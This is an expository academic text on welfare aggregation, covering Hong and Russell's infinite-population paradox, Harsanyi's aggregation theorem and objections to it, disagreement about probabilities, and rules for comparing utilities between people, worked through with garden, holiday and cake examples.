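Bounding each guest's utility would block this example, but not Hong and Russell's other one, in which nobody can win more than a cake. The guests belong to a red team and a blue team. Each team has infinitely many cohorts, with 2 people in the first, 16 in the second, 512 in the third and 2 to the power n² in the nth. The owner tosses a coin until it lands heads and chooses between two rules:

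- One Team Wins: a separate toss selects a team. If the first heads comes on toss n, everyone in cohort n of that team gets a cake.
- Both Teams Can Win: if the first heads comes on toss n + 1, everyone in cohort n of both teams gets a cake. If it comes on toss 1, nobody does.

Under either rule, a member of cohort n has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ⁺¹ of getting a cake, so the rules are equally good for everyone. Yet One Team Wins always gives out more cakes:

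| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Team Wins | 2 | 16 | 512 | 65,536 |
| Both Teams Can Win | 0 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

Hong and Russell prove that the conflict arises even without adding up cakes or assuming expected utility, because ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance are inconsistent with two modest assumptions about compensation. Interpersonal compensation says that for any benefits to finitely many people, large or numerous enough benefits to some finite group of other people would be better. Stochastic compensation says that a person who gives up a good that depends on one event can be compensated by a large enough good that depends on an equally or more probable event. Most theories of risk aversion satisfy the second assumption, so they don't escape the paradox.

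At least one of the four must be rejected. Bostrom and Arntzenius have proposed theories that violate statewise dominance. Hong and Russell regard this as a defect because the point of evaluating uncertain options is to get better outcomes, and these theories sometimes recommend an option that is certain to turn out worse than the alternative.

Ignoring small probabilities seems a more promising response, but the simplest version creates a new conflict. Suppose we ignore one-in-a-million chances, and a million people each hold one ticket in a lottery for a cake. The lottery is then worth nothing to any of them, so by ex ante Pareto it is no better than giving out no cake, even though someone is certain to get one.

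We could instead ignore every case in which the coin needs more than ten tosses. One Team Wins is then better for the members of cohort 10, because their cake comes on toss 10 instead of toss 11, and the conflict disappears. But this violates stochastic compensation. Suppose a third rule gives everyone a hundred cakes if the first ten tosses are all tails. A member of cohort 10 then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hundred cakes, but this counts for less than the 1 in 2,048 chance of a single cake under One Team Wins.

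Discounting is another consistent option. If everyone's welfare lies between 0 and 1 and the guests' weights have a finite sum, expected weighted welfare satisfies every principle except interpersonal compensation. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, giving 0.001 to the first guest is better than raising everyone from the twelfth guest onwards from 0 to 1. When the guests are successive generations, this is a discounted sum with a very high rate, and with a lower rate the same thing happens further in the future. Hong and Russell find such unequal treatment "rather scandalous". One can reject interpersonal compensation without it by holding that no gain to one person ever makes up for a loss to another. That view implies that saving a drowning child does not make the world better if the rescuer muddies her shoes.

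The remaining option is to reject ex ante Pareto. Some people think only the overall pattern of welfare matters, not who has which level. Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero imagined a population with one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone gains 1, the pattern stays the same, so on this view nothing has improved. A less drastic view still counts an outcome as better if it is better for everyone, but doesn't always count an option as better when it gives everyone better prospects. An option that exposes everyone to some risk of harm can then be worse than one that exposes everyone to a larger risk of the same harm.

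## Must the welfare of different people be added up?

In an infinite population, ex ante Pareto conflicts with other attractive principles. In a finite population the conflict disappears, but ex ante Pareto and expected utility theory together imply that people's utilities must be combined by adding them. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects of an act on everyone it affects but, as Greaves (2017) observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, he never tried to justify summing in particular.

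An argument for summing came from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people and has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over prospects satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Society's preferences, which the social utility function represents, satisfy the same axioms.
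- Society respects ex ante Pareto, and it also prefers any prospect that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

It follows that society ranks prospects by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

Here Uᵢ(p) is the expected utility of prospect p for person i, and the weights aᵢ are all positive. (Harsanyi originally assumed only that society is indifferent whenever everyone is, which allows negative weights.) None of the premises involves adding one person's utility to another's.

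### Where the sum comes from

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains the theorem with an example about two people and some fruit. The example here uses holidays instead. Ann and Ben both like Cardiff best (utility 1) and Amsterdam least (utility 0). Bangkok has utility 3/4 for Ann and 1/2 for Ben. On society's scale, sending both to Amsterdam has utility 0 and sending both to Cardiff has utility 1. Suppose that sending Ann to Cardiff and Ben to Amsterdam has utility 0.6, and the reverse has utility 0.4.

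1. Keep Ben in Amsterdam. For Ann, Bangkok is exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. It makes no difference to Ben which of these she gets, so by ex ante Pareto society is indifferent too. Society's utility for Ann in Bangkok and Ben in Amsterdam is therefore 3/4 × 0.6 = 0.45. By the same reasoning, its utility for Ben in Bangkok and Ann in Amsterdam is 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.2.
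2. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads sends both people to Bangkok and tails sends both to Amsterdam. In the second, heads sends Ann to Bangkok and Ben to Amsterdam, and tails does the reverse. Either way, each person has an even chance of Bangkok and otherwise goes to Amsterdam. By ex ante Pareto, the two tosses are equally good.
3. Society maximises expected utility, so both tosses have the same expected utility. If sending both people to Bangkok has utility x, then ½x + ½ × 0 = ½ × 0.45 + ½ × 0.2, and x = 0.65.

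This is a weighted sum of the two people's utilities, 0.6 × 3/4 + 0.4 × 1/2. (The weights 0.6 and 0.4 have to add up to 1, as we can see by putting Cardiff in place of Bangkok in steps 2 and 3.)

The numbers 3/4 and 1/2 come from the axioms for individuals. Ex ante Pareto links society's utilities to these numbers, and in step 2 it also makes it irrelevant whether Ann and Ben have good fortune together or separately. The addition comes from the axioms for society, because an expected utility is a sum over possibilities, which step 2 turns into a sum over people.

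The reasoning also assumes that Ann's and Ben's destinations can occur in any combination. Harsanyi relied on this assumption for decades before he stated it in 1992. Other proofs don't need it, but then the weights may not be unique. For example, if Ann's utility always equalled Ben's, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give the same ranking as equal weights.

### Diamond's coin

In 1967 Peter Diamond published a short objection. Suppose that either Ann or Ben can have a good, but not both, that it has utility 1 for whoever gets it, and that their weights are equal. If Ann gets it, the total is 1. If a coin toss decides who gets it, each has an expected utility of 1/2, and the total is again 1. Society must therefore be indifferent between giving the good to Ann and tossing the coin. Diamond thought that the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance, and concluded that society need not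 obey the axioms of expected utility.

The axiom at issue is independence. If society is indifferent between Ann and Ben having the good, independence implies that it is also indifferent to replacing "Ann gets it" with "Ben gets it" for one outcome of the coin toss.

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that ordinary standards of rationality also apply to society. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, replied that this begs the question, because the example tests what those standards are. The economist Mark Machina later described a mother who can give a present to either of her two children and prefers to draw lots. She violates independence, but her preference does not seem irrational.

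Harsanyi had a deeper reply, according to Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. He argued that Ann and Ben had already taken part in the "great lottery of life", in which each might have been the other, so a second lottery would add nothing. In 2010 Simon Grant and colleagues objected that a chance of being somebody else need not have the same value as a chance of receiving a good. Harsanyi's reply also seems to imply, implausibly, that nobody ever has a reason to draw lots, because the first lottery has already settled every claim to fairness.

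A better defence is to describe the outcomes more fully. If being passed over is worse for Ben than losing a fair toss, his utility when Ann gets the good without a toss might be −0.1 instead of 0. The total is then 0.9 without the toss and 1 with it, so the toss is better. But this works only if being passed over is bad for Ben himself. Someone who values fairness even when it benefits nobody counts something besides how people fare, and must accept that two prospects can be equally good for everyone without being equally good overall.

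### Chances and final shares

Giving up expected utility is not enough to justify Diamond's preference for tossing a coin over giving the good to Ann outright. Suppose society is indifferent between Ann and Ben receiving the good, and follows only the much weaker principle of statewise dominance, including the rule that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state. However the coin lands, the outcome is as good as if Ann had received the good outright, so society must still be indifferent between the toss and giving the good to Ann.

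The underlying disagreement is about what ought to be equal. An ex ante egalitarian looks at how evenly expected utility is spread across people, while an ex post egalitarian looks at how evenly utility is spread in each possible outcome and then weighs up the outcomes. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico gave an example in which the two disagree. Under one policy, Ann is certain to have a utility of 3 and Ben a utility of 1. Under another, a coin decides which of them has 4 and which has 0. The second policy gives both people an expected utility of 2, but it always ends in greater inequality.

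Prioritarians face the same choice. They add up people's utilities after applying a function, such as the square root, that makes a gain count for more the worse off its recipient is. They can apply the square root to people's expected utilities or to the utilities in each outcome. Two other rules are attempts at a compromise:

- Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1997 that society use several sets of weights and judge each option by its lowest weighted average. In one set, for instance, Ann's utility has weight 0.3 on heads and 0.4 on tails, and Ben's has weight 0.2 on heads and 0.1 on tails. Three more sets exchange the people, the sides of the coin, or both.
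- Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that for each outcome we find the equal level of utility that would be just as good, and then take the expectation of those levels. If we compare distributions by square roots, 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben is as good as 1/4 each.

| Rule | Ann has 1, Ben has 0 | Coin decides who has 1 | Coin gives both 1 or both 0 | Each has ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
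| Square roots of expected utilities | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Expected sum of square roots | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Lowest of the weighted averages | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected equal level | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the second and fourth rules prefer Diamond's coin toss to giving Ann the good outright. Fleurbaey's rule agrees with ex ante Pareto when everyone shares the same fate or when there is no risk, but it does not favour giving Ben a chance at the good.

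Judging people by their chances can favour a coin toss that is certain to end worse than the alternative. By the second rule, a toss for a good worth 0.9 scores 1.34, more than giving Ann a good worth 1. But the toss always leaves one person with 0.9 and the other with nothing, which is worse than 1 and nothing. The rule also makes choices inconsistent over time. If Ben wins the toss, tossing again still ranks above giving him the good, so society would want to keep tossing. The mother can refuse a second toss because both children have had their chance, but then her choice depends on a past possibility that never happened.

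Judging people by their final shares can mean overruling everybody. Roger Myerson noticed this conflict in 1981, and Mongin and Pivato illustrate it with two gambles on a coin:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility for each | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Ann 9, Ben 81 | Ann 81, Ben 9 | 45 | 12 |
| Second gamble | Ann 25, Ben 64 | Ann 64, Ben 25 | 44.5 | 13 |

Both Ann and Ben prefer the first gamble, but an ex post prioritarian chooses the second. She can defend this by pointing out that one of them is certain to end up with 9, and that the only thing she doesn't know is which one. Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that we should decide as we would with full information, and a fully informed prioritarian would choose the second gamble whichever person was going to lose.

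The choice also affects policy. Adler and Sanchirico, who favour judging final shares, note that this approach typically justifies spending more on preventing pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, which expose everyone to a small risk but harm a few people severely.

### A sum of utilities or a sum of welfare?

Even if we accept all of Harsanyi's premises, society adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Sen objected in the 1970s that utilitarians want to add up welfare, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. The cautious woman in the first section shows how the two can differ. Suppose Ann and Ben are both cautious about their welfare, and each has a utility equal to the square root of their welfare. If society gives their utilities equal weight, it is prioritarian about welfare. It prefers welfare of 5 for each (total utility 4.5) to 10 for Ann and none for Ben (total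 utility 3.2), although total welfare is the same.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem alone does not establish utilitarianism. They think it remains important because it links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If people ought to be cautious about risks to their own welfare, society ought to be averse to inequality in welfare to a matching degree. If people ought to be neutral about those risks, society ought simply to add welfare up.

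Weymark also worried that the sum may only reflect a choice of numbers. Cubing Ann's expected utilities does not change how they rank prospects. If we describe everyone's preferences by such cubes, society's formula adds up their cube roots. Any such change preserves separability, which means that how society trades off Ann's interests against Ben's does not depend on how well off anyone else is. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed out. But he denied that it gives a compelling reason to treat utilities as more than an ordering.

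Greaves questions whether welfare ever had a scale of its own that utility could differ from. A cube with edges twice as long as another's is clearly bigger, but its faces are four times as large and its volume is eight times as large, so "twice as big" is ambiguous. Greaves thinks that "welfare" was similarly vague before decision theory. People could say that one life went better than another without having settled on a measure of how much better. Harsanyi could therefore choose von Neumann–Morgenstern utility as the measure and then ask whether utilitarianism, so understood, was true. On this view, his dispute with Sen and Weymark is about what "welfare" means.

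We could instead measure welfare by counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, or by asking how many years in one condition are worth a year in another. The first measure requires us to assume that a more sensitive person gains more welfare from the same rise in income, and the second that each additional year in a given condition is worth as much as the last. Sen's objection stands if one of these measures is what people meant by welfare all along. Otherwise, we can no longer describe the woman in the first section as cautious about welfare, because that description needs a scale on which 50 is less than half of 120.

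In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen without denying that welfare has its own scale. They start with a utilitarian who already has welfare numbers for everyone and ranks sure outcomes by the total. Each person's numbers match her own preferences over sure outcomes. If the utilitarian can extend the ranking by total welfare to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises, the welfare numbers must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. This result requires some technical conditions, including that people's welfare can vary independently.

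The utilitarian is indifferent between 10 units of welfare for Ann alone, 10 for Ben alone and 5 for each. If Ann's and Ben's utilities were the square roots of their welfare, Harsanyi's theorem would make her rank outcomes by a weighted sum of those square roots. Her indifference between the first two outcomes requires equal weights, but equal weights make 5 each better than 10 for one person. Her sum of welfare and Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities can rank all outcomes the same way only if each person's utility differs from their welfare at most in its zero and unit. Any other society that satisfies Harsanyi's premises must then also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

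The argument also works in reverse. If Ann and Ben really are cautious about their welfare, no utilitarian ranking satisfies the premises. Each of them would prefer 5 for certain to a shared coin toss that gives both 11 or both nothing. Someone who maximises expected total welfare prefers the toss, by 11 to 10, and so violates ex ante Pareto just as the ex post prioritarian does. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that the premises are open to dispute, but they claim that someone who grants them can't dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to utilitarianism.

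Sen had also complained that society's weights could change whenever anybody's utility function did. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proves a version of the theorem in which the same weights apply whatever utilities people have. This version adds the condition that society's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two options. It does not determine what the weights should be.

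### When people disagree about probabilities

So far, Ann, Ben and society have all used the same probabilities. In Savage's system, each person has her own probabilities, which her preferences imply. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser found in 1979 that combining such people's preferences leads to an impossibility, and Mongin proved an impossibility from Savage's axioms in 1995. Suppose that Ann, Ben and society all satisfy these axioms, that ex ante Pareto holds, and that Ann and Ben rank at least one pair of options the same way. If Ann's and Ben's utility functions differ, their probabilities must be identical.

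Suppose that Ann gives a wet summer a probability of 0.6 and Ben gives it 0.4. Ex ante Pareto still requires society to add up their expected utilities. If it weights them equally, it multiplies Ann's utility by 0.6 and Ben's by 0.4 in a wet summer, and the reverse in a dry one. It therefore prefers to give a prize to Ann in a wet summer and to Ben in a dry one, even if the prize is worth the same to them in both. But under Savage's axioms, the ranking of two outcomes must not depend on the weather. This conflict would not arise if Ann and Ben had the same probabilities. Society could also avoid it by averaging their probabilities if they had the same utilities.

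Weakening Savage's axioms does little to avoid the impossibility. Mongin and Pivato report that it remains even if we replace the sure-thing principle with statewise dominance. We could allow the ranking of outcomes to depend on the state of the world, such as the weather, but then preferences no longer determine a unique set of probabilities. Weakening ex ante Pareto is more promising, because we may defer to people about what they want without deferring to them about how likely it is to rain.

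Consider a project that affects Ann and Ben as follows, where doing nothing has utility 0 for both:

| | Wet summer | Dry summer | Expected utility by own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (probability of wet: 0.6) | 20 | −25 | 2 |
| Ben (probability of wet: 0.4) | −25 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | |

Ann and Ben both want the project, although together they are certain to lose. Mongin called this spurious unanimity. They disagree about what kind of summer is likely and what kind they want the project to coincide with, and they agree on the project only because these disagreements cancel out. They cannot both be right about the weather, so their agreement is poor evidence that the project is good.

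In 2004 Gilboa, Schmeidler and Dov Samet proposed fixing this by applying ex ante Pareto only to options that depend on events whose probability everyone agrees on. This restriction excludes the project. Society's utility for outcomes is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probability for each event is a weighted average of individual probabilities.

People can also agree on a probability for incompatible reasons. Suppose that a fault lies in part 1, 2 or 3 of a machine, and that Ann and Ben both initially give these parts probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Ann then learns that part 3 is sound, and Ben learns that part 1 is. Each now gives part 2 a probability of about 0.04. They can choose between 100 each if the fault is not in part 2 and 100 each if it is. Both choose the first option, and they agree on all the relevant probabilities, so the restricted principle requires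 society to choose it too. But their combined information shows that the fault is in part 2, so the first option is certain to give them nothing.

The remaining possibility is to respect unanimity only about final outcomes and let society use its own probabilities. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse object that there may be no final outcomes, because an outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. They describe a case in which society keeps switching between two options as the description becomes more detailed.

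### Combining prospects without expected utility

Diamond rejected expected utility for society, and people with Allais's preferences violate it in their own choices. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, show how much of Harsanyi's approach survives without it. They go back to agreed probabilities and assume that a single ranking of prospects applies to everyone, so that we can say whether Ann's prospect is better than Ben's. The ranking must be transitive, but it may violate completeness, continuity and independence. Three conditions then determine how society ranks its options:

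- Anteriority: two options are equally good if each person faces exactly the same prospect in both.
- Reduction to prospects: if everyone is sure to end up equally well off, society ranks the options as the individual ranking does.
- Two-stage anonymity: if a lottery decides between two social prospects, exchanging people's positions within one of them makes no difference.

For example, suppose Ann has 10 and Ben has 0. Two-stage anonymity implies that tossing a coin to decide who has which is just as good. Each person then has an even chance of 10 or 0, so anteriority implies that tossing a coin to give both people 10 or both 0 is also just as good. Both people now share the same fate, so by reduction to prospects society ranks this option as an individual would. So society prefers 4 each to 10 for one person and 0 for the other exactly when an individual should prefer 4 for certain to an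 even chance of 10 or 0. In general, society ranks options as someone with an equal chance of being in each person's position would, which is how Harsanyi pictured an impartial observer in 1953.

The result depends on how individuals should rank their own prospects. If they should maximise expected utility, society adds up expected utilities. If they should instead prefer the prospect with the smaller chance of the worst welfare level at which the two differ, society compares the worst-off people first, then the next worst-off if they are tied, and so on. Other theories of risk make a person's weight depend on whether she is better or worse off than others, which many regard as a typical egalitarian view. All of these societies are still indifferent to whether we toss Diamond's coin, because someone with an equal chance of being Ann or Ben has an even chance of the good either way.

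However, without independence, society may violate ex ante Pareto. Suppose everyone should prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but should prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. This pattern violates independence much as Allais's does. In a group of 50, society can give 17 people either the sure $2,400 or the 33/34 chance of $2,500, and the other 33 get nothing either way. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 50 has a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 under the first option and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 under the second. Society therefore chooses the second, although it is worse for all 17 and makes no difference to anyone else.

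McCarthy and colleagues also consider a stronger version of ex ante Pareto that covers prospects nobody can compare. Together with two-stage anonymity, it excludes such cases and restores the sum of expected utilities. Because they do not assume completeness or continuity, the utilities need not be single numbers. For example, if there are several reasonable ways to weigh learning to read against living to sixty, each person can have a list of utilities, one for each way. One option is then at least as good as another only if its total is at least as high for every item in the list.

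## How can one person's utility be measured against another's?

Under Harsanyi's theorem, society adds up people's utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. Suppose Ann and Ben share a garden. They can dig a pond, lay a lawn with a birdbath, lay a plain lawn, or leave the garden as it is. Ann only wants water and Ben only wants a lawn.

| | Pond | Lawn with birdbath | Plain lawn | No change |
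|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Total if we multiply Ann's utilities by ten | 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten changes the best option from the lawn with the birdbath to the pond. It changes none of her own choices, because both scales represent her preferences equally well. The pond is the best option whenever one unit on Ann's scale counts for more than about 1.05 units on Ben's.

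In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins objected that economists had no scientific way to compare one person's utility with another's. Choices show how each person ranks the options, but not whether Ann gains more from a pond than Ben does from a lawn, so to claim that she does is a value judgement. Many economists agreed and tried to do without comparisons, for example by approving any change whose winners could afford to compensate the losers. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, reply that this test implicitly makes a comparison, because it treats an extra dollar as worth the same to rich and poor.

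They also think some comparisons are obviously true. If a donor gives $5 towards a mosquito net, the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain far more than the donor loses. In a companion paper, Greaves and Lederman distinguish comparisons of levels (Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave) from comparisons of units (the gap between those two lives is larger than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child). Adding up the utilities of a fixed group requires only comparisons of units.

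### Preferring to be someone else

If welfare consists in getting what one prefers, it is unclear what could make comparisons between people true, since each person's preferences form a separate ranking. Harsanyi looked for preferences that cover both people. Suppose Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish. Makena may also prefer eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. Philosophers call this an extended preference. If Makena's extended preferences cover gambles and satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a single utility function represents them and puts both dinners on one scale.

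The philosopher Matthew Adler has questioned whether such preferences make sense, since Makena could not possibly be Laurence. Greaves and Lederman answer that attitudes about who one is are already familiar among beliefs. For example, a shopper may know that someone is spilling sugar on the supermarket floor without realising that he is the one doing it. A preference also doesn't have to be for something achievable. A sick person can prefer to be well even when no cure exists.

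Deciding whose extended preferences should set the scale is harder. Harsanyi thought everyone's would agree. He argued that if two people seem to disagree about which life they would rather have, we have left out the causes of the tastes that go with each life, and the disagreement will vanish once we include them in the description. According to Broome, this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In his example, Olga prefers an academic's life and Neil a banker's. Even if we add to the description of the banker's life a love of money and the upbringing that produced it, Olga may still prefer the academic's.

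If people disagree, we have to combine their extended preferences somehow. Greaves and Lederman show that this can lead to a circle even if we respect only people's preferences about their own lives and the preferences that everyone shares. Suppose that everyone would rather be Olga than Neil if they had to be a banker, and Neil than Olga if they had to be an academic. Then:

- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
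- Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because everyone agrees.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
- Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because everyone agrees.

The circle cannot arise if anyone who imagines being Neil must adopt Neil's preferences about his own life. But Olga might think so little of money that she would want a banker's tastes to go unsatisfied even if she had them. If the theory allows this, it no longer guarantees that Neil is better off with the life he prefers.

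We could instead require rational people's preferences to follow the facts about who is better off. But if rational people can still disagree about which of two lives is better, those lives must be incomparable, and in a large population somebody will disagree about almost any pair. If all rational people must agree, the theory becomes circular, because which life is better depends on what it is rational to prefer, which in turn depends on which life is better. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, while counting people as rational only if their arithmetic is correct. They suggest that defenders of the preference theory either treat strength of desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people, or look for a common scale in the structure of each person's own preferences.

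### Scaling by rule

The best-known rule based on structure gives each person's best option a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0, then adds up everyone's utilities. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it by weakening the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no acceptable method can turn people's rankings into a social ranking. One of Arrow's conditions is that society's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. When comparing the pond with the lawn with the birdbath, we could then use only the fact that Ann prefers one and Ben the other. We learn how strong a preference is by bringing in further options, as when Ann is indifferent between the lawn with the birdbath and a 5 per cent chance of the pond. Dhillon and Mertens therefore drop the requirement that society ignore strength of preference,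 and prove that the 0-to-1 rule is then the only one that meets their conditions. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* reaches the same rule from three axioms about how a planner trades one person's chance of their favourite outcome against another's.

The garden utilities already run from 0 to 1, so the equal-range rule selects the lawn with the birdbath. Other rules equalise something else. Amartya Sen mentioned one that, with a fixed number of options, equalises the gap between the worst option and the average, and Andrew Sepielli mentioned one that equalises the gap between the average and the best. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord add three more in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, and favour equal variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The table weights the four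 options equally, leaves Ben's utilities alone and shows how each rule rescales Ann's.

| What the rule equalises | Ann's utilities multiplied by | Total for pond | Total for lawn with birdbath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Gap between average and best | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.03 |
| Gap between worst and average | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| Variance | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| Average difference between two options | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.07 |
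| Average distance from the median | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.10 |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the two rules about gaps because they treat mirror-image preferences differently. For example, one person might love one option in four and another might hate one option in four, with each indifferent between the rest. Equalising the gap between worst and average makes the first person's feelings about the special option count three times as much as the second's, and equalising the gap between average and best does the reverse.

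They object that equal ranges favour anyone who, like Ben, sorts all the options into two classes. They mostly discuss the parallel problem of how someone unsure which moral theory is true can put the theories on one scale. Sophie, for example, is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids certain acts, including lying. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer at the door even to save her family.

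### An equal say

The case for equal variance starts from the idea that everyone should have an equal say. To make this precise, we can treat a person's four utilities as the coordinates of a point. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has four equal coordinates and no influence on which total is highest. We can therefore measure a person's influence by the distance from their point to the nearest point with equal coordinates, which has their average utility in every place. The distance is 0.85 for Ann and 1 for Ben, so giving them an equal say means multiplying Ann's utilities by 1/0.85, or 1.17. This is the same as equalising their variances.

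The argument assumes straight-line distance. The same reasoning leads to equal ranges if we measure distance by the largest of the four differences, and to the rule about the median if we measure it by their sum. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice.

Their second argument treats preferences like votes in a large electorate, where a small increase in votes should be worth the same to each person. If its worth is only the chance of deciding the result, we have to equalise the average difference between two options across people. If its worth also depends on how much the voter gains by winning, we have to equalise variance. They tentatively prefer equalising variance, because they find this second version more natural and because variance is the only rule that both arguments can support.

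### Options that nobody chooses

Under both rules, options that nobody takes can affect the choice. Suppose that Ann and Ben could also cover the garden with gravel, which neither would suggest and which has utility 0 for Ann and −1 for Ben. Ben's range is now 2, so equalising the ranges halves his utilities, and the pond beats the lawn with the birdbath by 1 to 0.55. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow had already recognised this sensitivity to inferior options.

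Equal variance is also sensitive to how we count the options. Suppose the pond can be round or square, and neither Ann nor Ben cares which. If we count these as two options, Ann's standard deviation rises from 0.43 to 0.48 and Ben's falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Ann's utilities are now multiplied by only 1.02, so the lawn with the birdbath wins instead of the pond. Equal ranges avoid this problem because a duplicate never changes how good the best option is or how bad the worst one is.

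Equal variance therefore needs a weight for each option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the probability of facing that option, as the decision-maker would have judged it before seeing any evidence. To compare several people, we need one set of probabilities for all of them, but people's probabilities can differ, as the previous section showed.

We might set each person's scale using only the options available at the moment. When there are just two, every rule in the table gives the same gap to everyone who isn't indifferent, so the majority decides. But majority preferences can form a circle. Suppose Ann ranks pond, lawn, patio; Ben ranks lawn, patio, pond; and their neighbour Cleo ranks patio, pond, lawn. Two of the three prefer the pond to the lawn, two prefer the lawn to the patio, and two prefer the patio to the pond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that all such rules lead to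 circles if we rescale for each decision separately. They would instead use one scale for all the choices a person might face. This also allows a decision to matter more to one person than to another, but they concede that it is much harder to apply.

If we count every possible outcome and Ann's utility has no upper limit, her range is infinite, and no positive multiplier can reduce it to 1. Equalizing ranges therefore requires utility to be bounded above and below, while equalizing variances requires only that they be finite. If Ann's possible utilities are 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, her range is infinite but her variance is 2. With the St Petersburg utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the same weights, her variance is infinite too.

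*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that rescaling prevents people from gaining influence by reporting enormous numbers. But they can still lie about the pattern of their preferences. Under equal variance, Ben can get the lawn with the birdbath by pretending that a plain lawn is worthless to him, which lowers the standard deviation of his reported utilities to 0.43. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that every rescaling rule that respects the Pareto principle is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one party a dictator.

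### Mild and strong feelings

Suppose Ann has a twin with the same preferences, including preferences between gambles, but the twin's joys and pains are ten times as intense. Every rule based on preferences alone gives the twins the same utility scale. If the rule is meant to measure how much each twin really gains, this looks like a mistake.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention two other purposes for which a method of comparing utilities need not measure who gains more. We might think it unfair for a person with extremely strong preferences to dominate every decision, and so scale those preferences down even though we know that person gains more. Or we might think there is no fact about who gains more, and want a reasonable convention for reaching agreement. But neither reason applies to someone who adds up utilities to measure how much good there is.

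### A common yardstick

Arrow once said he had "no objection to adding them up if there's something to add". In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) look for something to add that does not depend on statistics about each person. They count people's utilities as comparable if there is a transfer that can be defined without mentioning anyone's preferences and t units of it always raise everybody's utility by t. Money would serve if an extra dollar were always worth one unit to everyone. For gambles, the transfer can be a shift of probability.

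In the garden example, we could shift probability from "no change" to an even chance of the pond or the plain lawn. Ann and Ben both gain 0.5 for each unit of probability shifted, so their scales stay as they are and the lawn with the birdbath wins. If we instead shift it to the lawn with the birdbath, Ann gains 0.05 and Ben gains 1. To make these gains equal, we multiply Ann's utilities by 20, and the pond then wins by 20 to 2. Caradonna and Raines show that when everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes, shifting probability from the worst to the best gives everyone's utilities the same range between those prizes. Other shifts that everyone welcomes give other weights for Harsanyi's sum.

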